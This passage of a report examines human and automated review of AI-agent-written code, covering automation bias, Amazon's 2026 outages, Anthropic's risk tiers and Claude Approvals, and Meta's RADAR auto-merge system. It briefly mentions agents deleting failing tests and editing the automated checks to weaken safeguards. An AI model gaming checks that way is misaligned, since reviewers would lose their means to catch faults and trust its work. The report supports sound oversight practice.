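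Reviewers who started from scratch found a median of 50% of the planted issues. Those who started from GPT-4's review also reported a median of 50%, even though that review already contained 42% of the issues on average. The odds of reporting an issue were almost identical in the two groups. Although the mean and median aren't strictly comparable, these figures suggest that reviewers who started from GPT-4's review found only about 8 of every 58 issues it had missed, or 14%. Part of the drop from 50% to 14% may be because the issues GPT-4 missed were also harder for people to find.

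Reviews that started from GPT-4's comments covered 371 different lines, compared with 484 for unaided reviews. They reported more issues, but the extra ones were mostly minor. They also took longer on average (56 minutes instead of 42), though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Even reviewers with the complete list took 57 minutes, because they had to check each comment against the code.

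GPT-4 is far behind current models, and a better automated reviewer would leave fewer issues for people to miss. But flagging an affected flow helps a reviewer less than a review comment does, because the reviewer still has to find the fault.

### Automation bias and missing flags

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a tool's output instead of checking for oneself. A reviewer might accept a false warning, or might overlook a real fault because the tool gave no warning. The second error is the main danger with flags. A reviewer who sees the online shop's four flags for the rounding change may assume that the program has ruled out everything else, including the invoice e-mail it failed to flag. Without the list, the reviewer might have asked where else the shop shows prices.

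Whether flags help overall depends on how much attention they move. Suppose a reviewer without flags catches a fault with probability *q*. With flags, the probability is *a* in a flagged flow and *b* in an unflagged one. If faults are equally likely in all affected flows and the analysis has recall *R*, reviewers catch more faults with flags only if

R·a + (1 − R)·b > q

or, provided that *a* is greater than *b*,

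R > (q − b) / (a − b)

Tufano and colleagues' results suggest about 50% for *q* and 14% for *b*. If a flag raised the chance of catching a fault to 70%, recall would have to exceed 64% for flags to help. With the shop's recall of 75%, reviewers would catch 56% of faults instead of 50%, but their chance of catching a fault in the invoice e-mail would fall from 50% to 14%. These numbers are only illustrative, because no experiment has measured *a* for flow flags, and a fault in an invoice would probably be harder to find than the average planted issue even without flags.

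The size of the bias may depend on how complete the guidance seems. A single comment from a colleague doesn't imply that the colleague has checked everything else, which might explain why Spadini and colleagues found so little distraction. A list of flows computed from the whole program, however, suggests a complete check. Showing where the analysis may have gaps, as BLIMP Tracer does when the build instructions change, should weaken that impression.

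Tufano and colleagues recommend showing automated comments only after the reviewer has finished a first pass. Delaying flow flags in this way would preserve the reviewer's own search but lose most of the time saving. Reviewers may also dislike the delay. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared two versions of an AI assistant at the Swedish company WirelessCar, one that gave its review at the start and one that answered questions on demand. Developers generally preferred the first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. The trial measured preferences, so it doesn't show which version helped developers find more faults.

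In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), the number of human comments per pull request didn't fall significantly after developers got an automated reviewer. But the comments could still have shifted towards the places that the tool mentions, which a count wouldn't show.

### Unaided reviewers also miss a lot

The best argument for flags is that reviewers without them already skip much of a large change. Even in Fregnan and colleagues' five-file change of about 250 lines, 30 of 106 participants found neither bug and only 26 found both. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, reviewers who didn't receive the complete list found every planted issue in only 12 of 48 reviews. An experiment cited in *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) found that reviewers perform worse on larger and more complex changes.

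Most review tools sort files alphabetically, so a reviewer who runs out of time or concentration is likely to neglect the later files. Fregnan and colleagues analyzed 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects and found that later files received fewer comments, even after allowing for their size and whether they contained tests. They suggest showing the most problematic files first. Flags that direct attention to checkout should improve on alphabetical order, even if they miss some flows.

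Flags are therefore likely to help most on large pull requests. A low *q* makes the recall requirement easier to meet, because reviewers who were already paying little attention have little to lose. For a 20-line change that someone would otherwise read carefully, the same incomplete list could do more harm than good. An experiment could test this by giving reviewers agent-written changes of different sizes, with faults planted in both flagged and unflagged flows.

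### What reviewers say would earn their trust

Agents also change what reviewers accept as proof that code works. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, recruited through open-source projects and LinkedIn. Each answered matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests, and 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-written ones. This allows comparisons within the same person, but the answers are self-reported, and asking about both kinds side by side may encourage respondents to report a difference. The researchers tried to limit this by always offering "no difference" as an answer.

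About 65% reported less initial trust in AI-written changes, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving them. The kind of evidence also changed:

| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the risky behaviour are what most often justifies approval | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| The reviewer's own reasoning through critical cases is what most often justifies approval | 28.5% | 55.2% |
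| Would block approval if part of the change remained uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |

Respondents were more likely to run or inspect tests when checking difficult logic in AI-written changes (65% compared with 52%), but less likely to regard passing tests as enough. They also gave higher priority to running the code themselves and lower priority to reading the pull request's description. Some distrusted any supporting material from an agent, and one wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code."

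Reviewers may be less strict in practice than these answers suggest. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and others in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision labelled as written by a person or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. In an older study, 37 students accepted changes labelled as machine-written slightly less often. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment, found that labelling code as AI-generated led reviewers to spend more time on it but not to examine it more closely.

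The survey had no questions about impact analysis, but flow flags could supply some of what respondents wanted. Of the 158 people who found AI-written changes harder to approve, 41% mentioned missing project context, such as business rules or effects on other parts of the system. With a flag that shows its path through the code, a reviewer would see some of those effects and could check the path without relying on the agent's explanation.

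## Case reports: how organisations changed their review rules

Software companies have changed how they review agent-written code without waiting for experiments. Some now require more human approval, others let most changes through with little or none, and several have published their reasons. These case reports can establish that a failure happened or that a rule exists, but not how common either is, because companies choose what to publish and some sell the tools they describe. The reports are also weak evidence about causes, since a company that rewrites its review rules has usually changed its AI models, tests and release process around the same time.

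### Bots, code completion and the first agents

Programs were submitting changes for review long before language models could write code. Google's tool Rosie takes one large scripted edit, such as renaming a function everywhere, splits it into small patches, tests each patch and sends it for review. Google also lets a "global approver" who knows that kind of edit approve all the patches. This adds little risk, because one script produced every patch and a mistake in the script will usually show up in a sample of the patches.

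Dependabot, which GitHub bought in 2019, opens pull requests that update a project's libraries. Many teams merge these automatically if the tests pass. The changed text is often just a version number, so a reviewer would have little to read, even though the new version may behave differently.

Code completion had less effect on review rules. GitHub Copilot, which appeared as a preview in 2021, suggested code as the programmer typed. The programmer accepted or rejected each suggestion and submitted the result as their own work, and a colleague reviewed it as before.

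In May 2025, OpenAI introduced Codex and GitHub introduced its Copilot coding agent, both of which can open their own pull requests. By February 2026, GitHub also let customers on two of its paid plans assign work to Codex and to Anthropic's model, Claude (GitHub, 2026). The shortcuts that worked for bots don't work for these agents. Each agent-written change is different, so approving one gives little reason to trust the next, and passing tests are weaker evidence when the agent may have written them.

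### Opposite rules for the same problem

In February 2026, StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to company systems, published an account of how its AI team forbids people to write or review code. The team reasons that people can judge a product by what it does. The team writes *scenarios*, descriptions of what a user should be able to accomplish, and keeps many of them outside the code so that agents can't tailor the code to them. Agents then run the software through the scenarios against imitations of outside services such as Slack and Jira, and a language model estimates how often a user would be satisfied. A scenario is close to a user-facing flow, but StrongDM runs the scenarios instead of working out which flows a change could affect. Like ordinary testing, this method depends on someone thinking of the right case.

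Newman and colleagues found the opposite rule in the guidelines of Debian and OWASP, which require a person to review every pull request. OWASP's older *Code Review Guide* gives a reason that still applies: scanning tools don't account for the context of the code, so a person has to decide whether a possible flaw is real and how much harm it could do. The rule also fits Debian's existing practice, in which a developer signs each package upload with a personal key, so a named person is responsible for what reaches users. Both organisations depend heavily on volunteers, who may not have the time or money to build a test system like StrongDM's.

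Salesforce kept human review but changed what reviewers see. Its internal tool, Prizm, groups the parts of a large pull request by purpose. According to Appajodu and Boyapati, it first divides the change without splitting functions. It then forms broad groups and merges related ones based on their dependencies, shared files and similarity of purpose. A change to server code and the matching change to a screen then appear together, even if far apart in the file list. Prizm also adds relevant work items, earlier pull requests and past defects. Analysing a large pull request can take five minutes, so the tool runs the analysis in the background.

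The company's reason was that reviewers of large, AI-assisted changes spent more time moving between files than thinking about behaviour. Grouping should help with that, but Appajodu and Boyapati give no figures on whether reviewers now find more defects. Splitting changes, a similar idea, didn't reduce missed defects in the earlier experiment. Grouping also leaves out unchanged code, such as the shop's gift-card form.

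### The Amazon outages of March 2026

On 5 March 2026, Amazon's retail website and app failed for about six hours. Affected customers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts. The outage tracker Downdetector received more than 22,000 reports, and Amazon blamed "a software code deployment", according to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026). The outage was one of four high-severity incidents in one week.

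Amazon's retail technology staff discussed the outages at their weekly meeting the following Tuesday. The Financial Times obtained a briefing note for the meeting that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one factor. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that the newspaper saw two versions of the note, and that someone had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, told staff that Amazon would introduce "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop, according to documents obtained by CNBC.

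The reported rule that attracted the most attention was that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied this and several other points in a public statement.

| Question | Press reports | Amazon's reply |
|---|---|---|
| How many incidents involved AI? | A pattern over several months, with AI-assisted changes as one factor | One of the recent incidents involved AI tools |
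| Did AI write the faulty code? | The briefing note mentioned AI-assisted changes | None of the incidents involved AI-written code |
| Do senior engineers have to sign off? | Yes, for AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers | No, Amazon introduced no such requirement |
| Was the meeting unusual? | Attendance was mandatory, for a "deep dive" into the outages | It was a routine weekly meeting |

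Some of these statements can be true together. An engineer who asks an AI tool for advice and then writes the code by hand has made an AI-assisted change without any AI-written code. But the reports and Amazon conflict on the approval rule, and probably on how many incidents involved AI, although the briefing note covered a longer period than Amazon's reply. The deletion doesn't show which account is right, because someone might have removed the reference to avoid embarrassment or to correct a mistake.

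Amazon's account of the one AI-related incident is also hard to follow. The company says the cause was unrelated to AI, but also that an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It seems to mean that its systems should have contained the engineer's error, wherever the advice came from. Amazon doesn't say which incident this was, so there is no good basis for blaming the six-hour outage on AI.

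Later accounts often leave out the dispute. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* and Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* both present the approval rule as fact, but neither offers evidence that Amazon adopted it. *Governing AI Agents* also recommends senior review for AI-assisted changes that affect revenue or customers, which may be good advice even if Amazon never adopted the rule.

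Amazon has confirmed a different rule, which makes peer review mandatory for access to its live systems. The rule followed a limited disruption to one of its cloud services in one region in December 2025, which the Financial Times linked to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. Amazon introduced the rule even though, as GeekWire reported, it blamed the disruption on a user who had set up access permissions incorrectly and argued that this could have happened with any tool.

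### What a list of affected flows could have changed

Amazon hasn't published the code behind the six-hour outage, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose an engineer edited a function that checkout, prices and account pages all use. Tracing the function's callers would have listed all three, and the reviewer would have known before the merge that a mistake could stop sales. But many harmless changes to the function would raise the same three flags, and the flags wouldn't have shown what was wrong with the code.

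If someone changed a setting or ran a command, as in the December case, the search might have had no changed function to start from. Bad advice from an old wiki is a similar problem. Static analysis works from the current code, so it doesn't go out of date as a wiki does, but engineers can't use it to check whether an operating procedure is still correct.

A list of affected flows could have helped Amazon most in deciding who should approve a change. The reported rule depends on the engineer's seniority and on whether AI helped. A junior engineer would need senior approval for an AI-assisted correction to a help page, while a senior engineer's AI-assisted change to checkout would need no extra approval. Treadwell's "controlled friction" is more sensible because it depends on what a change affects. To apply it, Amazon needs the search to identify changes in distant parts of the code that affect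 checkout.

The list could also help after a merge. If engineers release a change to 1% of customers first, they can use the flagged flows to choose which figures to watch, such as completed payments. If these dropped suddenly, they could stop the rollout before the other 99% lost the checkout. That would address the weakness Amazon named, that a user's error had a broader impact than it should have.

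### Automated reviewers

Anthropic launched an automated reviewer on 9 March 2026, the day before Amazon's meeting, according to Interview Kickstart's *Claude Code Now Uses AI Agents to Review Pull Requests*. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* explains that several agents look for bugs in parallel, check one another's findings to remove false alarms and rank the rest by severity. The tool posted a summary and commented on particular lines, but left approval to people. At launch, an average review took about 20 minutes and cost $15 to $25, so a team with 100 pull requests would have paid roughly $2,000 a day.

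Anthropic had been using the tool on nearly all its own pull requests. The share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. The announcement doesn't separate the tool's comments from those of colleagues, so the rise could come mostly from the tool's own comments. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect, but some may have ignored wrong findings without marking them.

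The tool found an average of 7.5 issues in pull requests with over 1,000 changed lines and 0.5 in those with under 50. Per 1,000 changed lines, that is fewer than 7.5 issues in the large pull requests and more than 10 in the small ones. Large changes may contain more repetitive code with few issues, or the tool may miss a larger share of their issues.

In one of Anthropic's examples, an engineer made a one-line change to a live service. The change looked routine, but an automated review tool warned that it would break authentication, and the engineer later said they wouldn't have noticed the problem. A flow analysis might well have flagged login as affected, but it wouldn't have explained the fault. However, when an automated review has no findings, nobody can tell which flows the tool checked.

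GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* reports that Copilot, GitHub's automated reviewer, had completed more than 60 million reviews, a tenfold increase in less than a year, and that more than one in five code reviews on GitHub involved an agent. These figures don't show how many pull requests agents wrote, or how many were merged without a person reading them.

The same guide gives human reviewers a ten-minute routine for agent-written pull requests. They first look for changes that weaken the automated checks, because an agent whose code fails a test can delete the test. Later they spend three minutes following the most important changed logic from input to output, a step that GitHub tells them never to skip. Flow flags could help with this step by suggesting paths that lead outside the changed files.

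Some teams have gone further and now require only an AI tool's approval to merge code, not a colleague's. A developer describes one such client team in Atomic Object's *Here's What I'm Learning from a New Policy on AI Code Review*. The developer regrets the policy because they used reviews to learn about unfamiliar parts of the system and to discuss technical preferences with colleagues.

### Anthropic's risk tiers

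Anthropic's Claude Code team, which builds the company's coding agent, has published the most detailed account of tiered review. The agent writes about 90% of its own code. Willison (2026) reports in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* that by July 2026 the Slack version, Claude Tag, was producing 65% of the team's product engineering pull requests.

The team's first published rule divided the work by expertise. In Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (June 2026), engineering director Fiona Fung explained that Claude handles style, tests and most bug-finding. People review legal risk, security-sensitive code and the boundaries between trusted and untrusted parts of the system. Product managers and designers judge whether a feature is good. Fung expected this division to change as models improve.

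By October, the team had turned it into a formal process, which *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes. Before a pull request opens, Claude runs the tests, and a second agent that hasn't seen the first one's work reads the change. Several agents then review the pull request for bugs, and another pass looks for security problems. An open finding from either review blocks the merge. A classifier, a model that sorts changes by risk, determines whether the change needs approval from zero, one or two people. After the merge, Anthropic's employees use the new version before customers get it. Meta's RADAR also uses a risk score to determine which changes can skip human review.

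*Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) lists billing code, the auto-updater and the files that control automated checks as always needing human review, whatever the classifier decides. These choices are sensible because a faulty updater may be unable to install its own repair, and an agent that can edit the checks can weaken every other safeguard.

The team aims for most pull requests to involve at most one person, who may be the author, without more reverts or incidents. Osmani, Lunt and Wang argue that whether someone read the code is a poor measure of what could go wrong with it. They also count time spent repairing bad code as part of the effort of review, so skipping a review saves nothing if someone has to fix the code later.

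From June to September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, but the total number of reverts may still have risen. If merges exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, there would have been 20% more reverts. The team also sometimes fixes a fault with another change, which wouldn't count as a revert. There was no comparison group, so better models or smaller pull requests could explain some of the improvement.

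InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of automated review overnight, and that the automated reviewer worked mostly on code that predated the change. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and prompts the author to reconsider the approach. The team also turns past incidents into test cases and rejects any change to the reviewer that doesn't improve its score on them.

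paddo, a developer who blogs under that name, objects that every automated reviewer in the process is Claude, so five votes may share the same blind spot. The blog gives figures from paddo's own projects, where a model from another company sometimes reviewed a change after Claude. In 29 of 51 such reviews, the second model found a serious bug. One was a refund that the program counted twice after a payment service timed out.

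These figures probably exaggerate the benefit of a second model. The serious bugs came from only about ten changes, one pull request accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews, and some of the bugs may have been introduced after Claude's review. Claude also decided which of the other models' findings were correct. A second review by Claude might have found some of the same bugs, but paddo didn't test this. Still, the objection is reasonable, and it applies to any process that counts several runs of one model as independent reviews.

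### Claude Ship and approval policies

In November 2026, Anthropic began selling a similar arrangement to other companies. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) describes three parts: the existing code reviewer, an agent called PR Steward, and Claude Approvals. PR Steward responds to review comments, repairs failing checks and resolves conflicts with other people's changes. After each update, it posts what it changed and how to undo the change. Anthropic designed it not to approve or merge anything.

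Claude Approvals decides who has to approve a pull request by following a policy that the team keeps in a file, as Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* explains. For the online shop, the policy might contain two rules:

```
rules:
  - purpose: "Payment code needs two people."
    paths: ["payments/**"]
    verdict: { claude: comments, seats: 2 }
  - purpose: "Claude may approve help pages."
    paths: ["help/**"]
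    verdict: { claude: approves, seats: 0 }
```

Each "seat" is one person's approval. If a pull request changes both folders, the stricter rule applies, so two people must approve it. The tool reads the version of the policy in the shared code, so an agent can't loosen a rule for its own pull request by editing the file. Rules can also depend on facts such as the number of changed lines, or on a model's answer to a question such as how risky the change is. A team can start in *observe mode*, in which the tool posts its decisions without enforcing them. Anthropic's *Claude Ship* recommends enforcing the policy once those decisions match the reviewers' own.

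A policy can require less human review than it seems to. For payment code, the author may count as one of the two required reviewers, which leaves one other reviewer. For the help pages, Claude can approve a change that neither a person nor the automated reviewer has examined, unless the team requires the automated review to pass first. GitHub may also count Claude's approval as the one approval that a project requires, so Anthropic tells teams in its training material to set GitHub to require approval from a code owner.

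Folder rules depend only on where the changed files are, so the payment rule wouldn't cover the change to commas in the shop's stock import. A flow analysis could connect that change to gift-card purchases, but it would usually run as one of the project's automated checks, and a Claude Approvals policy can't read their results. The team would have to make the analysis a separate required check that blocks the merge until a person has tried the flagged flows.

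## A deployed system with outcome data: risk-based review at Meta

Meta's RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) uses fixed rules, a learned risk score and a language model to select code changes that can be merged without human review. Meta reports that by May 2026, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Engineers reverted the merged changes a third as often as others, and the rate of production incidents was one-fiftieth that of other changes. But RADAR accepts only changes that already look safe, so these rates would be low even if its review caught nothing.

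### The growth in code

Meta built RADAR because its reviewers were falling behind. In one year, the average human-merged change grew by 105.9% in significant lines, and the number of changes per developer per month grew by 51%. If both figures describe the same changes, the average developer was submitting about three times as much code (2.059 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1). Meta attributes more than 80% of the growth in the number of changes to AI agents. Meanwhile, the share of changes that got a review within 24 hours fell.

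Users saw much less of this growth. A Reuters investigation, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), found internal data suggesting that agents weren't delivering the productivity gains executives had hoped for. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* reports that changes to internal platforms and infrastructure rose by 220% in a year, but new or upgraded features rose by only 36%. It also reports that major technical and security incidents rose by 40%, and the time spent dealing with them by 70%. Infrastructure teams had warned of reliability problems as early as March, as TechSpot also reports.

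None of these reports attributes any incidents to RADAR, but they show why a low incident rate per change isn't enough when the number of changes grows. If a company merges 3.2 times as many changes and has 1.4 times as many incidents, its rate per change falls by more than half, but its users face 40% more incidents.

### The Diff Risk Score

RADAR relies on the *Diff Risk Score*, an estimate of how likely a change is to cause a production incident. Meta developed it for code freezes, periods such as the Black Friday weekend when the company held back most changes. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta at one stage held back changes to folders that experts had listed as risky, including harmless edits such as new comments, and then replaced the lists with a statistical model. The model used about a dozen facts, such as the number of files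 changed, the author's experience, whether an earlier incident involved the same file, and whether the file belonged to a critical service.

The newest version in the study is a language model trained on past changes, each labelled by whether it caused an incident. The model takes a change's title, the author's test plan and the changed code as input and outputs 0 or 1, and the score is the probability it assigns to 1. The labels are unusually good because experts at Meta investigate each incident and identify its cause, while most researchers infer the cause from later fixes.

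Abreu and colleagues tested both models on 181,052 changes from July to October 2023, of which 305 had caused incidents.

| Share of changes held back, riskiest first | Incidents caught by the statistical model | Incidents caught by the language model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

The score ranks changes well but is a weak predictor of whether any single change will cause an incident. The riskiest 5% of changes included about 80 of the 305 that caused incidents, yet fewer than one in a hundred changes in that group caused one. In the safest half, about one in 2,600 did.

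Meta (2025) reports that during a major partner event in 2024, the score let developers merge more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked. It describes the effect on the live system as minimal but gives no numbers. Configuration changes are another large source of incidents, and Meta has had to develop separate models for them.

### How a change gets through RADAR

RADAR first sorts changes by source. Some come from *codemods*, programs that apply the same kind of edit in many places, using either a fixed script or a language model. Others come from RACER, which follows predefined instructions called runbooks to do routine maintenance, such as removing unused code. The rest come from developers, who may have used a coding agent.

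The source determines how low the risk score has to be. A threshold of P20 means only the safest 20% of changes qualify, and P50 means the safest half.

| Source | Risk threshold | Language model reads each change | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codemod with a fixed script | none | no | prior approval of the codemod |
| Codemod with a language model | P20 | yes | prior review of its configuration |
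| RACER runbook | P50 if on an approved list, otherwise P20 | yes | 60-day safety record, daily cap |
| Developer | P5 by default | yes | eligible role and on-call team |

These are the main settings, but each organisation within Meta can choose its own. One has relaxed the threshold for bots so far that the score has practically no effect, and the decision depends on the language model.

RADAR then applies eligibility rules and simple static checks. It leaves a change to human reviewers if the change belongs to an open-source project, affects code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (a US law on financial reporting), or needs an additional review for some other reason. Bots must have a record of safe, uncontroversial changes. RADAR also excludes developers' changes that are unfinished, that someone has already rejected, or that contain certain phrases or touch certain files. Interns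 must have worked at Meta for at least 60 days.

If the risk score is low enough, a language model called the RADAR Review Agent reads the changed code. It treats refactoring, added logging, updated tests and the removal of unused code as signs of safety. It can also accept a change in the program's behaviour if the change seems correct and low-risk, but not an update to business logic that needs human judgement. To accept a change, the agent must rate its confidence at least 8 out of 10 for every part of it, and a single sign of risk sends the whole change to a person. The agent rates itself, so a rating of 8 doesn't mean that it is right 80% of the time.

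The last stage is *deterministic validation*, which checks the change against fixed rules before the merge. The results of automated builds and tests must also be in an "allowed state", which may be looser than requiring every test to pass.

RADAR adds two safeguards for bots. It sets a daily limit for each runbook, ranging from 10 to 2,000 changes, and it waits for a set period before merging an approved change so that a person can still reject it. The delay helps only if someone looks, which is hard to ensure when RADAR has reviewed as many as 25,000 changes in a day.

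Developers' changes go through two steps. A change that passes *RADAR Verification* can be merged immediately, and a colleague reviews it afterward. RADAR then applies stricter criteria, and a change that meets them gets *RADAR Approval* and needs no human review. The author can still choose to wait for a colleague's review.

### Time saved

Median review time, which includes waiting, was 35% lower for RADAR's changes than for human-reviewed ones. Meta also reports a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time from publishing a change to closing it, but a time can't fall by more than 100%. The reduction was about 77% if the figure means that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer (4.3 times as long), or about 70% if it means that they took 3.3 times as long.

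Some of this difference would exist without RADAR, because small, simple changes are usually quicker to review. Meta describes its analysis as similar to *difference-in-differences*, a method that compares how two groups change over time. But it doesn't publish the full model, so outsiders can't tell how well the analysis accounts for the size and simplicity of the changes.

### How much of the safety record is selection

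Suppose a score flags 10% of changes as risky, and these include 60% of the changes that will cause an incident. The other 90% of changes include the remaining 40%. Relative to the average change, the risks are

flagged: 0.60 / 0.10 = 6

unflagged: 0.40 / 0.90 ≈ 0.44

A flagged change is therefore 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one. If skipping review didn't change the incident rate of unflagged changes, a company could merge them all without review and truthfully announce that they caused incidents less than a thirteenth as often as flagged ones.

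Abreu and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of this effect at Meta. The riskier half of changes contained 88.5% of those that caused incidents and the safer half 11.5%, a ratio of nearly 8 to 1. Choosing the safer half by score alone could therefore explain much of RADAR's advantage. The other filters would have to contribute a further factor of about 6.5 to reach 50 to 1. That seems possible, because the review agent favours changes to tests, logs and unused code, which rarely cause incidents even with little review. The estimate is rough because it uses 2023 data from one organisation and RADAR's thresholds vary.

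The revert rate also suggests a selection effect. Meta trained the score to predict incidents, not reverts, so choosing changes by score should reduce incidents more than reverts. RADAR changes have one-fiftieth the incident rate of other changes but one-third the revert rate. The gap may have other causes, since a team might revert a harmless cleanup because it was inconvenient.

Meta gives both rates as shares of the changes that RADAR reviewed, but RADAR did not merge 203,570 of those, and it is unclear whether people did. If no one merged them, they couldn't cause an incident or need a revert, and leaving them out would raise both of RADAR's rates by a factor of 1.6, to about half and one-thirtieth of the rates for other changes. If people merged them after a normal review, the figures include human-reviewed changes and don't measure automated review alone.

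A subtler problem is that the model behind the score was trained on changes that people had reviewed. Suppose edits to a certain file often contain mistakes, but a careful colleague always catches them. The file then has no incidents in its history, so the model rates edits to it as safe. If RADAR lets those edits skip human review, the mistakes will start to reach users. Retraining on newer data would correct the score, but only after some incidents had happened.

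Meta's best evidence on whether human review would have helped is in a footnote. The footnote seems to mean that experts examined every incident involving RADAR's changes and concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them. This is plausible, since reviewers miss many faults, but the experts were judging after the fact what a reviewer would have caught. They probably had few incidents to examine. If other changes caused incidents at the 2023 rate of 0.17%, RADAR's 331,720 merged changes would have caused about 11.

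Whatever the reason for the low rates, few of the changes that skipped human review caused a serious failure. The rates are much weaker evidence that more changes could safely skip it. When Meta relaxed a threshold from P25 to P50, the share of eligible changes that RADAR approved rose to 60.31%, and Meta concluded that safety hadn't suffered. But it reports incident and revert rates only for all 535,290 changes together, so the changes between the 25th and 50th percentiles could have been several times as risky as the rest without this showing in the total.

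### What a causal test would need

Meta could test whether skipping human review does harm by randomly assigning RADAR-approved changes either to merge immediately or to go to a colleague for review first. Both groups would start with similar risk. Meta would have to keep every change in its original group for the analysis, including those that reviewers rejected or sent back, because preventing bad merges is part of what review does. It should also count small faults that engineers fixed later without a revert.

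Incidents may be too rare to be a trial's main outcome. If RADAR's changes cause one incident per 30,000, as the 2023 rate implies, a trial would need about 1.4 million changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that human review halves the rate. That is several times as many as RADAR had merged in total. A smaller trial could measure reverts and later fixes, which are more common.

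Meta has already run randomized trials on high-risk changes. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues) tested a new review process on 15,794 changes in the riskiest 5%. For a random half, a system assigned an extra reviewer and warned code authors who tried to merge without resolving the risk, though they could bypass the warning by giving a reason. Reviewers left 6% more comments on these changes, and code authors abandoned 13% more of them. The share with a final score below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56%, while the time from publication to merge rose by only 0.45%.

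The trial's design deals with selection bias, but its outcomes don't show that the process prevented incidents. An author can lower a change's risk score without making the change safer, for example by rewording its title or test plan. At the 2023 rates, about 70 changes in each group would have caused an incident, enough to detect a large effect, but Paraspatki and colleagues report only comments, scores and similar measures. A second trial, with 5,372 changes, compared two ways of choosing the extra reviewer. The new method led to 9.94% more comments from that reviewer but had no significant effect on the final risk score.

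Meta could also look for harm from skipped reviews without running a new trial. Where the threshold is P50, a change at the 49th percentile can skip human review and one at the 51st can't, although their risks are nearly the same. If skipping review does harm, changes just below the threshold should be reverted more often than changes just above it.

Outsiders can't do this analysis because Meta doesn't release data on individual changes, but they can test the idea on their own code. *DRS-OSS* (2025) describes an open-source risk scorer, trained on changes to Apache projects, that a team can retrain and run on a single graphics card with 20 gigabytes of memory. Before letting any change skip review, the team could check how many of its past incidents came from changes the scorer rates as safe.

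### Risk scores and lists of affected flows

Reviewers can use a risk score to decide how much to worry about a change, and a list of affected flows to decide where to look. In the online shop, a reviewer who saw a high score for the new `roundPrice` would know to be careful, but wouldn't know to check the order history. The list of flows would include the order history, but it would be just as long if the agent had only renamed a variable.

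Scores are therefore better for choosing between changes, and lists for guiding the review of one change. A model trained on past incidents may underestimate the risk to a flow that has never had one, even if many customers depend on it. Static analysis can flag that flow on its first day, but it will miss the invoice e-mail until the map includes a link to it.

Meta has tried to make its score more specific by highlighting risky parts of a change. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) does this with *attention weights*, numbers that show how strongly a language model drew on each part of its input. The paper favors these over written explanations because a model can generate a convincing but false reason. But the highlights can only cover text the model received, so for the new comma rule they couldn't include the gift-card form.

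RADAR has the same limitation. Its eligibility rules, blocklists, risk score and review agent all work statically, without running the program. As Meta describes them, none traces a changed function through its callers to a user-facing flow. The older statistical model came closest, because it took account of whether a file belonged to a critical service. The comma rule might well pass all of these checks as a one-line correction to a stock import. The review agent could classify it as business logic, but would have to guess that customers also type prices into a form.

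Automated tests run the program, and Meta has a separate system that generates new tests for each change to reveal a concrete difference in behaviour. *Catching Bugs Before They Land* (Thummala, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this approach with AI reviewers that only read code.

A team could combine the two methods by using the score to decide which changes need a person and the list to show that person which flows to try. But if a low-scoring change skips human review, nobody will see its list. Changes flagged as affecting a few critical flows, such as checkout and login, should get human review whatever their score. The new rounding rule would then go to a person because it reaches checkout. Almost every edit to the shop's logging function would too, unless the team filtered out edits that don't change behaviour.

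## Work records: how agent-written changes are reviewed in practice

Meta knows which changes skipped human review because RADAR selects them. On GitHub, a developer can merge a pull request without recording whether anyone read it, so researchers rely on the comments that people and automated reviewers leave. Five of the studies below use AIDev, a collection of more than 932,000 pull requests that Li, Zhang and Hassan compiled in 2025. Its agent-written changes come from the 2025 versions of OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code, and agents have improved a lot since then. Because the five studies share this collection, a mistake in it, such as a bot labelled as a person, can affect all of them.

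### Who comments on agents' pull requests

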